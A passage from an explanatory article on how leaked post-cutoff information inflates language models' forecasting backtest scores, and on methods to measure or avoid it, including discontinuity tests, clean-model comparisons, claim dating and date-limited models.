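Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.18 on questions from after it. Leakage accounts for none of the difference if the model simply had better background information about the earlier period, and for all 0.08 if the model would have scored 0.18 in both periods without leakage. A researcher who assumes that the model without leakage would have done no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, can only place the inflation between 0 and 0.15. Equal scores before and after the cutoff wouldn't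 prove that the backtest was free of leakage either, since leakage could have offset harder questions in the earlier period.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't have to remember the whole answer to gain from leakage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast from its honest value h towards the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The weight w is 0 without leakage and 1 with complete recall. Subtracting y from both sides gives

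p − y = (1 − w)(h − y).

If b = (h − y)² is the honest Brier score for the question, the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b. The inflation is the difference between them:

b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w).

A forecast pulled halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5) gets 75% of the full inflation, because w(2 − w) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Suppose the honest forecast was 30% and the event happened, so b = 0.49. A halfway pull raises the forecast to 65% and lowers the Brier score to 0.1225, a reduction of 0.3675, or 75% of 0.49. Even w = 0.3 gives 51% of the full inflation.

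Because of the factor b, leakage improves the score most when the outcome is surprising. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, complete recall would have improved the score by only 0.01. Ten fully remembered answers of that kind would inflate the total less than the one half-remembered surprise, so the number of leaked questions is a poor measure of the damage. The formula does not cover leaked information that misleads, such as a false news report from after the forecast date.

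### A jump at the cutoff and a clean comparison

Measuring how much leakage inflates a model's accuracy requires information from outside the backtest. One method, *regression discontinuity*, compares Brier scores just before and just after the training cutoff. It assumes that accuracy without leakage would change gradually over time, and that the training data contain no outcomes from after the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the Brier score at the cutoff then measures the leakage just before it.

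This method needs an accurate cutoff date and enough questions on both sides of it. The jump in accuracy at the cutoff may understate leakage, because few people have yet written about events from the last weeks before the cutoff, and some events just after it were already practically decided. The method also cannot measure leakage on much older questions unless the researcher assumes how accuracy without leakage would have changed over time. When Zhang and Stadie applied the method to programming problems, different assumptions gave corrections of opposite sign.

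Their other method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the model with a clean model, one whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. In the invented example, the model's Brier score worsened by 0.08 between the two periods. If the clean model's score worsened by 0.05 on the same questions, the estimated inflation is the remaining 0.03, and the corrected score for the earlier period is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13.

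The clean model can be less accurate overall, because the comparison uses only the change in each model's accuracy over time. But that change has to match the change the other model would have shown without leakage. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its accuracy hardly changes, and the comparison counts the stronger model's legitimate advantage as leakage.

To test both the formula and the jump, Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage. They trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), mixed with news-style reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports were identical except that one copy's included the real outcomes and the other's did not. The number of reports per question varied randomly from 0 to 64.

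The copy trained on the outcomes improved its Brier score by about 0.01 with a single report, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. It did not improve on questions without reports. With 64 reports, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups compared, but too high for the hardest questions.

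The jump appeared at the right date but was too large. It was 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, while the true average inflation was 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the model towards "no" on every question. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, when few answers were "yes", but more afterwards. A jump therefore includes both the inflation and any harm that the leaked text does to later forecasts.

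Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to leading models:

| Comparison | Models tested | Estimate (positive suggests leakage) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the model's own cutoff, relative to two models with later cutoffs | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant |
| Jump relative to archived live forecasts | GPT-5.5 | +0.078, significant |
| Jump relative to archived live forecasts | GPT-5.4 | +0.037, not significant |
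| Change over time relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to +0.020, none significantly positive |

The two results for GPT-5.5 differ partly because the comparisons differ. ForecastBench had stored forecasts that related OpenAI models made before the outcomes occurred, so those forecasts could not contain leaks. The two models in the top row had cutoffs only a month after GPT-5.5's and may have memorised the same outcomes, which would offset some of the effect of GPT-5.5's leakage on the comparison.

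The significant jump is good evidence of some leakage in GPT-5.5, but its size is uncertain. The comparison used only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it, and similar comparisons found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff.

The other results do not rule out leakage in the remaining models. The tests in the top and bottom rows could easily miss leakage below about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, and the effect of 64 planted reports was small enough to be missed. Qwen3.5's developer gives only a year as its cutoff, so the dividing date probably fell within the training period, and leakage could have inflated results before and after that date equally. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5 as the clean model also raised Qwen3.5's estimate from 0.020 to 0.055.

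The jump did appear in one set of programming problems where researchers had already documented contamination. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems dated just before their own training cutoffs than of those dated just after.

### Dating each claim in the reasoning

These methods estimate leakage over a whole set of questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers and Ryan Chen, describes how to check a single forecast for leakage. Its program, introduced in the last section, sorts the claims in the model's written reasoning into nine categories. Claims in some categories count as safe or leaked by definition. For the rest, the program searches for sources and uses their publication dates, because a model can invent the dates it gives. A claim dated only "2023" counts as known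 from 31 December 2023.

The program then measures each claim's influence by having the model forecast again from different subsets of the claims. The influence is a *Shapley value*, the average change from adding the claim over all the orders in which the claims could come. Suppose a model forecasts 50% with no claims, 60% with claim A, 80% with claim B and 85% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 7.5. B adds 30 or 25, an average of 27.5. If only B leaked, the leaked share of the influence is

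27.5 / (7.5 + 27.5) = 79%.

Twenty claims have over a million subsets, so the program estimates the values from a sample.

The main experiment used 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested. Every model was told the forecast date. The researchers added a date-filtered web search, a check for late claims, both or neither. Each cell gives the leaked share of influence, followed by the Brier score:

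| Added to the instruction | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| Search and check | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

The top row reflects what the models learned in training, since they had no search tool. Search improved every model's score but brought in more late information. When the check was added to search, Qwen and Kimi kept more than half of the improvement, while Claude had gained almost nothing from search.

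The rows are not perfectly comparable. Without search, the model checked its own reasoning, whereas with search a separate step verified each claim. That step also classified claims the same way as the program that measured leakage, so some of the low rates in the bottom row result from the design.

How much a model gains from its memory depends on the task. The researchers told Qwen3.5 that it was 1 December 2019 and asked it to rank shares by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaked claims had 26% of the influence, and the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.41. With search and the check, the leaked share fell to 12% and the correlation to 0.23. On US Supreme Court cases, where older rulings are a good guide, the same change halved the leaked share but barely changed the Brier score, which went from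 0.185 to 0.182.

The method checks written claims, so it cannot remove what a model has learned. In the last step of the full version, the model makes a forecast from only the question and the claims that passed the check. It still has the same weights, so an outcome it learned in training could shift its probability without appearing as a claim.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Training a model on nothing written after a chosen date avoids the problem at its source. *NoLBERT* (2025) introduces a small model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. It leaves out older text as well, because words change meaning between eras. Other groups have produced a series of models with yearly cutoffs, mainly for research in finance:

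- He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, turned an earlier series called ChronoGPT into chat models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.
- Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and took about 2,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip, or the equivalent on several.
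- Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, fed a larger model text in date order and saved a copy for each year from 2013 to 2024. It has 4 billion weights and read a trillion tokens, about ten times as many as each DatedGPT model.

DatedGPT's developers select web pages by the date on which someone copied them, as FABENCH's do.

Chat models also need examples of questions and good answers, and most of the available ones were written recently by people or programs. He et al. had GPT-4.1 discard every example that might contain knowledge from after 1999. Yan et al. had a current model write new examples from each year's documents, using only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words. But another current model chose the documents, so the selection could still favour subjects that became important later, as today's search rankings do.

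Both groups looked for leaks afterwards. He et al. asked their models to complete lists of US presidents, and none correctly named the winner of an election after its cutoff. But the models also got 16 of 83 answers about earlier elections wrong, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the right one was missing from a model's training data. Yan et al. measured how well each model predicted the wording of company news. For the 2020 version, headlines became steadily harder to predict after 2020, as expected if its training data contained nothing later.

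The date limit has so far come with a considerable loss of ability. Kelly and colleagues compared models on seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge:

| Model | Weights | Limited by date? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 1.5 billion | Yes | 48.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 version | 4 billion | Yes | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | No | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | No | 66.1% |
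| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | No | 69.2% |

Kelly and colleagues write that removing look-ahead bias reduces performance "very little", but this is true of only some tests. For example, their model scored 79% on a test of everyday physical situations, close to Gemma 3 4B's 80%, but 54% on easy science questions, where Gemma scored 82%. On average, their model did no better than an ordinary one a quarter of its size. They attribute most of the gap to scale, which is plausible, since their larger model clearly beat their smaller one.

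All these models are also much less capable than the ones people now use for forecasting. Judges preferred the answers of He and colleagues' models only 13% to 17% of the time when comparing them directly with those of a small Qwen chat model from 2024, which was trained on about 31 times as much text. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, the date-limited chat models that Yan and colleagues tested scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Ordinary models of similar size did little better. Date-limited models can sort headlines, but they could hardly do the research that the questions in the last section require.

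Some tests in finance only require a model to sort headlines. These tests usually report a *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by its volatility. In one such test, He and colleagues traded shares based on the models' reading of news and got a ratio of 0.95 with their own model and 1.76 with a larger ordinary one. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is genuine. The rest could come from leakage or from the larger model's better reading of the news.

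Comparing versions of one model largely avoids that ambiguity. Yan and colleagues asked models whether each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good or bad for a company's shares. They first used the version from the year before each headline, and then the 2024 version for every headline:

| Model | Sharpe ratio, earlier versions | Sharpe ratio, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, chat version | 3.20 | 3.65 |
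| Kelly and colleagues, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues, chat version | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Disagreements between DatedGPT's 2024 version and the earlier one also helped predict returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much more favourable the 2024 version was than the earlier one was associated with a next-day return 0.26 percentage points higher. ChronoGPT's predictions were too weak to give a clear result. Some of DatedGPT's gain may reflect better training text, since its later versions also score slightly higher on general tests, but Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gain.

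Kelly and colleagues did not find the same advantage in their test. They used past returns to learn how to trade on the model's internal numerical representation of each article, rather than asking the model for a verdict. From 2014 to May 2020, the date-limited versions performed about as well as the final version, and one did better. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text changes these representations without making them more useful for predicting returns. Asking a model directly whether news is good for a share may give memorized outcomes more influence on the result, so the size of the bias probably depends on how a researcher uses the model.

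These comparisons are possible only because someone saved or trained the earlier versions. Outsiders cannot remove the later text from a leading commercial model's training. Zhang and Stadie note that a clean replacement would need a training cutoff before every test question, which would leave it too out of date to stand in for the original.
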